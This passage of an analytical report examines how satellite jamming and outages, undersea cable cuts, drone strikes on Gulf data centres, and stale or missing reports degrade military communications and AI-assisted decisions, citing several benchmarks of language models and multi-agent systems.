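SpaceX has not publicly explained its response. Activists told AP (*Free Starlink access for Iran seen as game changer for demonstrators*) that the company made the service free on 13 January and sent out a firmware update to counter the jamming. Stepanets believes the update let terminals find their position from Starlink's own signals instead of GPS, a method SpaceX had developed for Ukraine. NasNet credited its work with Starlink's engineers for the improvement in Tehran. That is plausible, but Iran may also have changed its jamming in the same period.

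### Thousands of satellites, one operator

Destroying a few satellites would do little to a network like Starlink, whereas one successful shot would destroy KA-SAT, which is a single satellite. Suppose a Starlink terminal has ten satellites in view and an attacker destroys 5,000 satellites at random, half the constellation. The chance that all ten are gone is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000, and even then another satellite would soon come into view. The network would lose half its capacity, so service would slow down in busy areas.

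The satellites still depend on the same company's software and control network. In August 2025, a global Starlink outage during a test left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats drifting off California without contact for almost an hour (Jeans, 2026, *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX*). Jeans does not give the cause, but thousands of satellites are very unlikely to fail together by chance, so the fault was probably in something they share.

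Starlink had also struggled in April 2025, when the Navy ran several boats and drones at once and they needed more data than the connection could carry. The Navy's safety report on those tests also blamed Silvus radios and a Viasat network system, so more satellites would not necessarily have solved the problem.

Central control lets an operator repair every terminal quickly. SpaceX could respond to Iran's interference within days because it could update terminals remotely. But an intruder with the same access could disable terminals just as widely, as the attackers did with Viasat's modems, and so could a faulty update.

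The owner can also withdraw the service. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had unexpectedly switched off Starlink for Ukrainian troops who were trying to retake territory. Ukraine later worked with SpaceX to stop Russian troops from using Starlink. In May 2026, SpaceX removed a little-known feature that showed customers a terminal's own estimate of its position, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Researchers Can Still Exploit Starlink for PNT* (2026). Some people had been using it as a backup for GPS.

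### What a second provider costs

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues in Jeans's article that the military should accept the risk of outages because Starlink is available almost everywhere. That makes sense for a machine that can safely wait an hour, but is less convincing for boats meant to fight China, which could cause an outage or attack during one.

A second provider helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weak points, including its ground stations and control software. Alternatives to Starlink in low orbit are limited. OneWeb has about 650 satellites and a fraction of Starlink's bandwidth, and its terminals are bulkier and harder to set up, according to Pultarova and Kim. As of January 2026, Amazon had only recently begun launching its network.

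Geostationary satellites are a more independent backup, but their distance delays signals. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up and back down, so a remote pilot waits at least half a second to see the result of a command. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres in that time. The same exchange through a satellite 550 kilometres up could take less than a hundredth of a second, plus any delays on the ground. The geostationary link is therefore much better suited to reports and new orders than to steering.

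Each extra provider usually requires another terminal, which adds weight, uses power and costs money. A large boat can carry two, but many small drones can't. A force could instead put both terminals on a larger vehicle that relays messages to the drones by radio, but the drones would then depend on a single relay.

Providers can also limit what an intruder can do. Under an approach called zero trust, the network checks every command, even one from inside, before a modem runs it. This might have stopped the Viasat attackers after they got through the VPN. But a cybersecurity specialist told Valentino that extra checks slow down the staff who keep the service running. Sending each update to a small group of terminals first would limit the harm from a bad one, but in a case like Iran's it would delay the fix for everyone else.

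Protecting satellites in orbit is more expensive. France, Germany, India and Japan have started programmes for "bodyguard" satellites or expressed interest in them. A satellite can also dodge an approaching spacecraft, but each manoeuvre uses fuel and shortens the satellite's working life.

A government that doesn't want to depend on a private owner can build its own constellation, but this takes years. By June 2026 China had launched 368 satellites for its two planned rivals to Starlink, less than 4% of the number SpaceX had in orbit.

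## Cut undersea cables and the loss of distant data centres

Virtually all data that crosses oceans travels through glass fibres in cables on the seabed, as Hsu (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In CircleID's *Submarine Cable Resilience Faces Growing Threats From Aging Fleets and Concentrated Ownership*, the network scientist Geoff Huston counts 607 cable systems in service, with a total length of about 1.5 million kilometres. A drone that connects first to a satellite may still depend on these cables, because the ground station passes its data on by cable.

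### From slower traffic to lost connections

When a cable breaks, routers at each end stop offering it as a path, and traffic moves to the next best one. This usually takes seconds or minutes if the network's owner has arranged capacity on another cable. After the Australia-Singapore Cable broke in Indonesian waters on 4 September 2026, its traffic went from Australia's east coast through Japan, the United States and Hong Kong (Mok, 2026, *Major Cable Breaks Between Perth and Singapore Reported in Indonesian Waters*).

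Light travels about 200,000 kilometres per second in glass, so a detour of 10,000 kilometres adds a tenth of a second to a round trip. Someone typing questions to a language model wouldn't notice, but a remote pilot might.

Further cuts use up the spare capacity. Suppose an island has five cables that can each carry 10 terabits (trillion bits) per second, and its users need 30 in total.

| Cables cut | Capacity left (terabits per second) | Share of traffic that fits |
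|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 100% |
| 2 | 30 | 100%, with nothing to spare |
| 3 | 20 | 67% |
| 4 | 10 | 33% |
| 5 | 0 | none |

Real networks slow down before they are full because traffic comes in bursts. But one surviving cable could carry all of a government's urgent traffic if operators can give it priority over other traffic. *Thwarting Communications Blackout* (2026) similarly argues that China could isolate Taiwan from the global internet only by cutting every cable, and that Beijing might leave some connection in place as a route for cyberattacks and disinformation.

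### The repair queue

*Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026) reports that fishing gear, anchors and other accidents damage undersea cables roughly 150 to 200 times a year, and that about 22 ships in the world can repair them. That averages seven to nine repairs per ship a year. At two weeks each, they take up 14 to 18 weeks of a ship's year, so the fleet copes well in peacetime.

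Now suppose an enemy cuts twelve cables in a region with three repair ships, and each repair takes two weeks:

12 cuts ÷ 3 ships × 2 weeks = 8 weeks

Three ships can repair only three cables every two weeks, so if twelve are cut, the first three return to service after two weeks and the last three after eight. If the enemy cuts four more every two weeks, the backlog keeps growing.

Two weeks is a reasonable estimate for the repair work, but it excludes the wait for a ship and permits. Two other cables off Perth, Indigo West and Indigo Central, had developed faults on 8 and 9 August. In mid-September, the plan was to restore Indigo West by 24 October, eleven weeks after the fault, and the Australia-Singapore Cable eleven days later. Vocus, which owns the Australia-Singapore Cable, had agreed to let Indigo West go first so that traffic would have a working route while its own cable was powered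 down.

War would lengthen the queue for cable repairs. A repair ship has to stay near the fault for days, so it would probably need a naval escort, which might not be available. The repair also requires a crew willing to go, spare cable, and an insurer that will cover a conflict zone.

Who owns the repair ships may matter even more. Nikolich and Gallo point out that cable repairs in the Pacific rely on three operators, and that a Chinese state-owned company ultimately controls one of them, S.B. Submarine Systems. In a war over Taiwan, China could keep those ships in port. If the region in the example lost one of its three ships, the twelve repairs would take twelve weeks instead of eight. The US Navy has had no cable repair ship of its own since it retired the *Zeus* in 2025.

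### Accident, suspicion and sabotage

Accidental cuts are so common that an attacker can easily pass off a deliberate one as an accident. The strongest public evidence of hostile intent is a Russian exercise that damaged no cables. In spring 2026, Russian deep-sea submersibles practised deploying a weapon against cables near Svalbard, according to a Reuters report in MarineLink's *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise* (2026). Two 1,400-kilometre cables there connect the world's largest satellite ground station to mainland Norway. British, Norwegian and American forces confronted the Russian vessels, which left without finishing the exercise.

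Britain and Norway had already announced in April that they had uncovered a covert Russian operation in the area. The evidence for a new weapon is weaker because it comes from two anonymous Western officials who wouldn't explain how the weapon works. The Kremlin denies sabotaging NATO countries.

The Perth faults are suspicious, but sabotage is unproven. Something damaged the insulation on both Indigo cables in quick succession, in a zone where ships may not anchor. The cables' owner, Subco, noticed a vessel behaving oddly nearby and reported a potential crime to the police. The summary of *Major Underwater Internet Cable Damage In Australia Raises Suspicions Of Targeted Attacks* (Greenbaum, 2026) describes investigators as working on the assumption of sabotage. But according to Mok, the police had said only that they were assessing Subco's report. An anchor dropped by mistake can cause the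 same kind of fault.

Taiwan's Matsu Islands, close to the Chinese coast, have had far more cuts. Huston counts 27 between 2018 and 2022 on the cables to Taiwan's main island, and four more major outages by the end of 2025. The Taiwan Strait averages only 70 metres deep, so anchors and fishing gear easily reach the bottom. In early 2023, both cables failed and 14,000 people lost internet access. Sight Magazine reported that the authorities' initial findings blamed a Chinese fishing vessel and a Chinese freighter, but that they had no evidence Beijing had ordered the damage. The ships' role is fairly well supported, but it is not known whether they damaged the cables on purpose.

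Other claims have less evidence behind them. *Undersea cable connecting Egypt and Syria has been cut* (Morales, 2026) reports that Syria's government blamed a "systematic sabotage campaign" when a cable to Egypt failed in June 2026. Windward counts at least 11 cables damaged or cut in the Baltic between October 2023 and the end of 2025, but a count isn't evidence of who or what caused the damage.

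A volcanic eruption in 2022 set off an underwater landslide that cut Tonga off for five weeks, and full restoration took almost 18 months. This is good evidence of how long repairs can take even when repair ships are not under attack.

### What satellites could replace for Taiwan

Taiwan's 15 international cable systems provide more than 100 terabits per second, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Most Critical Resilience Questions of Them All*. That is about 4.6 megabits per second for each of Taiwan's 21.7 million internet users, or roughly enough for one video stream.

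Suppose, generously, that 20 satellites could serve the island at once, each carrying 100 gigabits (billion bits) per second. Together they would carry 2 terabits per second, which is 2% of the cables' capacity, or about 92,000 bits per second for each user. The cables aren't always full, so satellites could replace somewhat more than 2% of actual traffic, but ordinary internet use would still be impossible.

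The government's most important traffic needs much less than the cables' full capacity. A reserved 10 gigabits per second, one ten-thousandth of that capacity, could carry 2,000 live video streams at 5 megabits per second each. After the 2023 cuts, a microwave link initially restored only about 5% of Matsu's bandwidth, and residents had limited internet for 50 days. 9DASHLINE's *Ukraine's real lesson for Taiwan's communications resilience* concludes that backup capacity can preserve priority communications but not normal digital life.

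Taiwan doesn't yet have its own satellite network for backup communications. Six satellites that it is developing or has ordered will miss the government's 2027 deadline, so it has turned to Amazon's network, according to Chuang's *Taiwan taps Amazon Leo for next-generation government satellite network* (2026). Aviation Week's *Citing Starlink Problems, Taiwan Pushes 300-Sat Multinational Network* (2026) reports that Taiwan's space agency also wants a multinational constellation of more than 300 satellites. Until that exists, Taiwan's backup will depend on a foreign operator, with the same risks that Starlink's users face.

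### What AI can do over a thin link

How much an AI system loses depends on what it has to send. In the table, a text query is 8,000 characters, including the answer. The small model has 8 billion parameters stored in 4 bits each, and the large one has a trillion parameters in 8 bits each. The times assume nothing else is using the link.

| Traffic | Size | 10,000 bits per second | 1 megabit per second | 100 megabits per second |
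|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text query and answer | 8 kilobytes | 6 seconds | under 0.1 seconds | under 0.001 seconds |
| Live video | 5 megabits per second | impossible | only at much lower quality | 20 streams |
| Small model download | 4 gigabytes | 37 days | 9 hours | 5 minutes |
| Large model download | 1 terabyte | 25 years | 3 months | 22 hours |

Text queries work on all three links, although a remote model may take several more seconds to write its answer. A force should download its models before a war, because even the small model would take more than a month on the slowest link. Updates can be much smaller, and a 50-megabyte file of changes to an existing model would arrive in under seven minutes at 1 megabit per second.

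Even a short question to a distant model can require sending a lot of data. An analyst who asks what happened in an hour of drone video has to upload the video. At 5 megabits per second, that is 18 gigabits, which would take five hours to upload over a 1-megabit-per-second link. The analysis therefore has to run where the video is stored, or someone has to pick out a few images to send.

In August 2026, Taiwan slowed mobile data across the centre of the island for half an hour to test how it would cope with a limited connection. Millions of people could not stream video, share photos or make video calls, according to *Taiwan gingerly tests how it would cope if China choked its internet* (2026). Yip (2026) reported in *Taiwan's internet blackout drill tests cyberattack readiness* that the drills left out southern and eastern Taiwan, which are critical for the military and industry. Servers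 abroad also remained reachable, so the exercise could not show which local services would stop working without them.

### Local systems that need remote services

A headquarters may have its own computers, data and AI model and still be unable to use them after a cable cut, because other parts of the system may rely on servers abroad without the users knowing. The failure can come long after the cut, and the delay varies with how engineers set up each system.

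| Remote service | When users notice its loss | Local substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up network addresses | Minutes to a day, as stored addresses expire | An address server on site |
| Login | Hours, as current sessions expire | A login server on site |
| Encryption keys | At the next restart, when the computer has to fetch the key again | A protected key store on site |
| Maps | When someone opens an area that the computer has not stored | Maps stored in advance |
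| Licence check | Days or weeks, at the next scheduled check | A licence that works offline |

If a cable fails at nine in the morning and login sessions last twelve hours, the system runs normally all day, and staff may conclude that it can work without the cable. By the night shift, the sessions have expired and nobody can log in. If a power cut also restarts the computers, the disks may stay locked because the key is stored on another continent.

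Moving these services on site creates security problems. A local key store needs protection from capture. A headquarters that is cut off may not learn that a colleague's account has been stolen, so its login server will keep letting the thief in. Shorter sessions limit that risk but lock legitimate users out sooner if the login server is remote.

Taiwan's main island would keep its internal fibre network even if it lost every undersea cable, but local apps that use foreign login or payment servers could fail. The domestic network is also fairly concentrated. Three providers have about 80% of the market, according to 9DASHLINE, compared with 33% for the top three in Ukraine. Taiwan has only seven active exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, while Ukraine has 20.

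### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone strike nearby damaged an AWS site in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The strikes damaged buildings and power supplies, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage.

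AWS expects individual data centres to fail, so it divides each region into at least three availability zones, groups of data centres that can take over from one another. AP reporter Kelvin Chan (2026) explains in *Iran's revenge* that the zones are far enough apart that one fire shouldn't affect two of them, but all within 100 kilometres of each other. That distance gives little protection against drones with a range of hundreds of kilometres.

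The attack disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, so customers who kept copies only in those two had no working copy in the region. The third zone kept running but suffered indirect effects, according to Briefly's *War in Iran Damages Multiple AWS Data Centers, Challenging Multi-AZ Assumptions*. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reported that AWS's management console and command-line tools also deteriorated. Customers would normally use these tools to move their systems elsewhere.

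Many services recovered quickly by moving to other regions. EnterpriseAM, a business news site, moved its website and restored missing data by hand from its local computers. It reported that the ride-hailing app Careem, the delivery app Talabat and several financial apps were working again.

Banks, hospitals and government agencies that were legally required to keep data inside the country could not restore service abroad and had to wait, according to Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. He also describes the disruption as "regional and global", but all the affected services he names are in the Gulf. Chan's description of it as localised fits those examples better.

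The damage was much worse than AWS first thought. In early March, it expected to need at least a day to restore power and connections. By 30 April, it was warning of several more months, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). A second zone in Bahrain had also failed that month, taking the whole region offline. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that AWS said on 15 September it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. Most customers had moved by then, using backups or data they could still reach.

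It is unknown whether Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain affected military AI. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks. Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was deliberate and linked it to the centres' support for enemy military and intelligence work. AWS declined to comment on the claim, and no public evidence shows that American military systems were in the damaged buildings.

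A near-peer enemy could make this kind of recovery much harder. Gulf companies could move to Europe or Asia because they still had working connections there. Kahn notes that seventeen cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. If Iran or its allies had cut many of them in the same week, customers might have had intact backups abroad that they could barely reach.

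### Copies, isolated services and spare routes

A copy of an AI system in a nearby data centre stays available when undersea cables are cut, but it is probably within range of enemy missiles. A distant copy is safer from attack but depends on the cables. A force that expects both missile strikes and cable cuts therefore needs a copy in each place.

Copying a model is fairly easy because its files rarely change, but data change constantly, and a force that copies them once an hour can lose up to an hour's reports. The backup site also needs enough free computers to run the model. Justin Copie, who heads an AWS partner company, said that computing capacity for AI is scarce (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). A force that hasn't reserved machines in advance may have to compete for them with thousands of other customers trying to move to the same place.

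Gulf organisations seem to have two competing priorities. In figures from the analyst firm IDC (2026), 30% of organisations prioritised designs spanning several regions and zones, and 31% prioritised data centres under local control. Local control helps if a foreign supplier withdraws or the cables fail, but it can also keep everything within range of the same drones. The Emirates are considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. These would be harder to hit, although cooling equipment and power lines would still have to reach the surface.

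Spare cables, like spare satellite providers, help only if they don't share a weak point. If several cables come ashore at the same landing station, one missile could cut them all. Taiwan opened another cable to Matsu in September 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *New Taiwan-Matsu cable boosts communications resilience* (2026), but it still crosses the same shallow strait. Nordic research networks are planning an Arctic route to Japan and North America to avoid the Red Sea, but that route would pass close to Svalbard, where Russia held its exercise.

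Nikolich and Gallo want the United States to name one authority to decide which cables are repaired first, and to expand the Cable Security Fleet, which pays private owners to keep cable ships available to the government. Setting clear priorities would cost little, and with them repair crews could restore the most important routes in the first two weeks. Extra ships would cost more and take time to build and crew. In the twelve-cut example, having six ships instead of three would bring the last cable back after four weeks instead of eight, so some headquarters would still have to rely on on-site services for a month.

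## What lost and outdated messages do to machine decisions

A headquarters behind a cut cable or a drone in a jammed area still has to make decisions with the information it last received. Engineers call this condition partial observability. The machine only ever has occasional, imperfect evidence about the state of the world, so it acts on an estimate, called its belief. A useful belief includes how uncertain the estimate is. New reports reduce that uncertainty, and without them it should grow as the world changes.

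### How a belief decays

Suppose a drone spots a vehicle that can travel at up to 15 metres per second, then loses sight of it for 40 seconds.

greatest distance travelled = 15 × 40 = 600 metres

A single dot on the map is accurate only at the moment of the sighting. Forty seconds later, the vehicle could be anywhere within a circle of about 1.1 square kilometres. After 80 seconds the circle is four times as large, because its area grows with the square of time. Some parts of the circle are more likely than others, because roads and rivers limit where the vehicle can go and few drivers travel at top speed in a straight line.

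An identification can also become outdated. Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability that a group of parked trucks is an enemy command post. Command posts move often, so assume a 5% chance each minute that the identification stops being true.

confidence after ten minutes = 0.95 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

If a commander requires at least 90% confidence before approving a strike, this identification is good enough for only about one minute. Many systems would still display 95% after ten minutes, because that number is the model's score for one image and nothing recalculates it. Even the original score may not have been a reliable probability, since vision models are often overconfident about images unlike their training images.

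How quickly a system should lose confidence in an old report depends on what the report describes. A bridge usually stays in place for years, while a rocket launcher may leave within minutes of firing. Someone has to estimate the rate for each kind of target, but an enemy who has noticed the drone will probably move sooner than usual.

A missing report can also be evidence. Suppose a drone reports once a minute and three reports in a row are missing. If the link normally loses 5% of messages at random, chance alone would cause this about once in 8,000 times, so something has probably happened to the drone or the link. If the link normally loses 80%, it would happen about half the time, and the gap is only weak evidence of a problem. Software therefore needs an estimate of the link's normal loss rate to interpret a gap.

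### A simulation of six communication failures

*AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) simulated teams of four agents on a 20-by-20 grid. In the navigation task, a coordinator told each agent its next waypoint. In the search task, the coordinator sent agents to different zones to find hidden targets. In the perception task, the agents merged their detections into a shared map. The study tested each of six impairments at 11 levels of severity, with 30 trials at each level.

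The table gives results at the worst level for agents that sent each message once. The perception score, F1, combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects that the agents report.

| Impairment | Waypoints reached | Perception score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 95.8% |
| Latency: messages arrive half a second late | 65.8% | 95.8% |
| Packet loss: 80% of messages disappear | 10.0% | 95.8% |
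| Bandwidth collapse: the link has no capacity left | 3.6% | 95.8% |
| Asynchronous updates: agents work from states up to 10 steps old | 52.2% | 95.8% |
| Stale memory: information about other agents goes 20 steps without a refresh | 2.5% | 14.0% |
| Conflicting evidence: 40% of observations are corrupted | about 49% | 14.0% |

The 49% follows from the average drop across all six impairments.

Agents with no communication wandered at random and reached 3.6% of their waypoints, so stale memory was at least as bad as no communication. The harm from stale memory was clearer in the search task, where agents found 26.8% of the targets with good communications, 20.7% when they had none and wandered at random, and only about 9% when they followed outdated instructions.

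These are small grid simulations, and their agents depend on a coordinator by design. Each agent had only three waypoints to visit, which a real drone could store before takeoff. A drone that had stored its route, or could plan with its neighbours, would not have to wander if it lost contact with the coordinator. The size of the collapse is therefore a poor guide to how real drones would perform. The difference between losing messages and receiving bad ones is more likely to apply to real drones, because it comes from how the agents merged their data.

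### Why the merged map failed

For each square, the agents kept the highest value that any of them reported. A lost message therefore didn't erase other agents' detections, but a false detection overrode any number of correct reports that the square was empty. Each agent then merged the result into its own map, so false detections could accumulate.

A score of 14.0% is what a map would get if it marked all 400 squares as occupied when only 30 contained objects. The score was the same whether the data were 4 steps old or 20, which suggests that the map was already full at 4 steps. The test therefore reveals more about the merging rule than about the effect of age. In practice, a slightly old report of parked vehicles would still be mostly right.

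The agents' resistance to lost messages on this map is also less impressive than it looks, because they scored 95.8% even without communicating.

A stricter merging rule would reduce false detections. Suppose four drones can see the same square, and each wrongly reports an object there 5% of the time when the square is empty. Accepting any single report produces a false detection 18.5% of the time, while requiring two drones to agree cuts this to 1.4%. If each drone detects a real object 80% of the time, two or more will still report it 97% of the time. But the rule would reject every object that only one drone can see, and such objects would be common when few drones are in contact. These figures also assume that the drones' errors are independent, and a good decoy could fool all four at once.

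### Sending twice and weighting by age

The simplest remedy Bansal and Gangwani tested was to send every message twice. If losses are independent, the chance of losing both copies at 80% packet loss is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The share of waypoints reached rose from 10.0% to 21.9% at that loss rate, and from 55.0% to 86.1% at 40% packet loss.

Sending each message twice helped less when losses came in bursts, because an interruption that blocks the first copy usually blocks the second. At 40% loss in bursts, it raised the result only from 58.3% to 68.3%. Jamming often comes in bursts, so this is probably the more realistic test. Sending the copies further apart would help, but the second copy would be older when it arrived.

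Repetition also uses bandwidth. When both methods had the same bandwidth, the agents that sent twice had to cut each message in half and reached only 34.2% of waypoints, even on a perfect link. Much of that penalty comes from a wasteful message format. The simulation used 12,800 bits to name one of 400 squares, when nine bits are enough. Ten copies of a nine-bit message would take 90 bits, and if each copy had an independent 80% chance of being lost, the chance of losing all ten would be 11%. A real message would be somewhat longer because it also needs an address and error checking.

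The other remedy was to give older messages less weight:

weight ∝ e^(−0.3 × age in steps)

Under this formula, a fresh message gets about 20 times the weight of one that is ten steps old. In the perception task, the weighting made no difference at any rate of decay, because the task used a rule that keeps the highest value and ignores the weights. Weighting could work in a system that averages reports, but the weights always add up to one, so four reports that are all 20 steps old count as much as four fresh ones. A Kalman filter avoids this problem because its uncertainty grows between measurements. Weighting by age also requires accurate timestamps, and it gives full weight to a false report that has just arrived.

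Bansal and Gangwani suggest a "circuit breaker" that stops the merging when the link gets bad. This would have preserved the perception score, since each agent did well alone. In the navigation task, it would have left the agents wandering, so it is useful only if the machine has a fallback plan.

### Language models with missing reports

If information is missing from the reports a language model summarises for a commander, the model could notice and ask for it, decline to answer, or carry on as if the reports were complete. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on wars since 1945, removing a growing share of the sentences in each briefing. Three language models scored the resulting plans from 0 to 1 against a checklist. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the judges, scored 0.84 with the full briefing, 0.74 with 40% of its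 sentences removed and 0.52 with 60% removed.

When more than 40% of the data points were missing, the models often relied on whatever simple figures were left. For example, a plan might be based on a comparison of troop numbers if the details about terrain and civilians were gone. The models did not consistently become more cautious or ask for clarification. Contradictory reports did more damage than missing data. Opus 4.6 scored 0.48 when 40% of the data points were replaced by conflicting ones, and models tended to pick one version arbitrarily.

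The falling scores are weaker evidence than this behaviour. Nobody can identify every priority target from a briefing that no longer mentions some of them, so human planners would presumably have done worse too. The sample prompt also told the model it must draft a detailed plan. The checklist gave points for targets, forces, timing and protecting troops but none for asking a question, so a model that sensibly asked where the civilians were might have scored badly.

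Research outside the military suggests that models often recognise that information is missing and answer anyway. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions, even though the benchmark accepts a request for clarification as correct. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that models may detect that a question lacks essential information and still give a definite answer. Extra training improved both detection and abstention but did not close the gap between them. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it.

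This makes the problem easier to fix than if the models didn't register the missing information at all. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs that information is missing, then makes the system abstain or ask a question. In tests on four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, it performed nearly as well as a detector given the right answers. The tests used questions and dialogues, so they don't show how well it would work on battlefield reports.

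Teams of models can also lose information when they summarise. To save bandwidth, a machine might send only a probability instead of the evidence behind it. Suppose a drone can see which of two markings a vehicle carries, and headquarters knows which marking friendly forces are using that day. If both markings are equally likely, each side alone would estimate a 50% chance that the vehicle is friendly, and combining the two estimates still gives 50%. If the drone sent the marking instead, headquarters could tell whether the vehicle was friendly.

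Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested a similar problem, in which one model knew a customer's requirements and another knew the product's specifications. Combining their probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the facts gave it in all 60. Even with a full table of 1,024 entries, a model answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly, and it needed more room for reasoning to get all 25. Asking for the one relevant entry also got all 25 right and used a quarter of the message allowance, but it requires a working two-way link.

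### Language models with outdated reports

Outdated information is harder to notice because nothing in the text looks wrong. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) changed a fact after an AI agent had read it. In one task, the location of a clinic session changed before the agent confirmed a booking. Claude Opus 5 completed none of 16 bookings correctly. It completed 2 correctly when reminded to check and given a link to the source, and 15 when shown the current location.

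In an insurance task, the same model re-checked the policy without a reminder and got all 10 cases right. The instructions for that task referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, which may explain much of the difference. If so, telling a model that a fact must be current when the model acts could help. Showing the model the current value worked best for the bookings, but a headquarters that has lost its links doesn't have that value to show.

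Even when a newer report arrives, a model may not use it. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents had the correct latest value in 55 test episodes and acted on it in only 30. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested a subtler problem, in which a new fact makes an old one false without mentioning it. In its example, a user cycles to work and later reports a broken leg. A military equivalent might be news of a flood that makes a planned river crossing impossible.

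Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the general models, scored 55% overall. When both facts concerned the same thing, such as where the user lives, it recognised the outdated one 92% of the time when asked about it directly, but only 30% of the time when asked a question that depended on the old fact still being true. A staff officer who asks which aircraft should strike a command post is asking the second kind of question, because it depends on the command post still being there.

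Chao and colleagues also built a memory system that checks older entries whenever new evidence arrives and marks the outdated ones. It raised a much weaker model's score from 9% to 68%. But even with this system, the model gave suitable advice less than half the time when a question mentioned neither the old fact nor the new one.

Adding timestamps did little to help language models decide when to check information again in one set of tests. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on conversations in which the model had looked something up earlier, and compared its decision on whether to look again with human judgements. Guessing would score 50%. The best model scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with them. Most models responded to timestamps by checking more often, whether or not a check was needed.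 Stating the elapsed time directly made little difference.

Training on examples of this kind produced large gains. The models tested were from 2025, so newer ones may do better. In the meantime, ordinary software can calculate each report's age and remove expired reports before they reach the model.

Asking a model to review its own old information is less reliable. According to *ERRAND* (2026), models approve too much of it, and a real check uses up an action. A surveillance drone, for example, might have to fly back to look again and leave another area unwatched.

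### When an old picture looks complete

The people using the system may not catch what the software misses. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, warns that merging many sources into one picture can narrow commanders' perceptions and constrain their choices. The experts who contributed to that work judged humans to be the most vulnerable part of military AI, ahead of data, algorithms and computers. This is expert opinion, not a measurement, but someone could plausibly overlook an outdated position or unsearched ground on a tidy map.

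Outdated information can cause deadly errors even when communication links work. On 28 February 2026, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on a Bloomberg investigation. The school building had once belonged to the military base next door. The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that officers had created the target coordinates from outdated intelligence.

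An analyst flagged the change in 2019, but with a tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the targeting software contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence. CNN's three sources said officials ignored these warnings for "expediency". Both accounts can be true, since software can warn that a record is old without containing the correction.

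It is less clear how much AI contributed. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven helped identify top-priority targets in the campaign. Bloomberg's sources said that an unreleased Pentagon review listed over-reliance on AI as one cause, along with old satellite imagery and staff cuts. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI goes further than those sources did. In July, Frankel (2026) reported in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* that the full story was still unknown.

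If CNN's account is right, a warning that staff can ignore is not enough protection. A display could lower the confidence figure as a report ages, replace a vehicle's dot with a circle showing how far it could have moved, and shade ground that no sensor has covered recently. The software could also block a strike based on an expired identification until somebody confirms it.

Blocking strikes would put a force at a disadvantage in a near-peer conflict. With the 5% rate of decay and the 90% threshold in the earlier example, a headquarters that received no new data for about a minute could no longer approve a strike on the command post. Commanders would be tempted to lower the threshold or switch the rule off. Without the rule, they might approve the strike ten minutes later because the screen still showed 95%, when the real figure was 57%.

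## How a team of machines coordinates without a central controller

When the agents in AgentComm-Bench lost contact with their coordinator, they wandered at random because they had no other way to divide the work. A team of drones or ground robots can avoid this if it doesn't need a coordinator.

With a central commander, one machine or headquarters collects everyone's reports and gives each machine a task. The commander can look for the best plan for the whole team, but this arrangement also concentrates communication, computing and authority in one place (Lott and Honary, 2026, *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*). Each decision depends on the network to carry reports to the commander and orders back.

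Machines that choose their tasks independently need no messages, but they often choose the same task. If three machines picked at random from three tasks, they would cover all three in only 6 of 27 cases, or 22% of the time. Machines that start close together would probably do worse, because they would all rank the same task first.

Machines can also agree among themselves by exchanging short messages with whichever teammates are in range.

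### The consensus auction

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presented the consensus-based auction algorithm (CBAA), a widely used way to coordinate machines without a central controller. Every machine follows the same steps.

1. Score: the machine scores every task, for example by how quickly it could get there.
2. Bid: it considers only tasks where its score beats the highest bid it knows of, and bids its score on the best of them.
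3. Exchange: it sends its neighbours a list of the highest bid for each task and who made it, and copies any higher bids from their lists.
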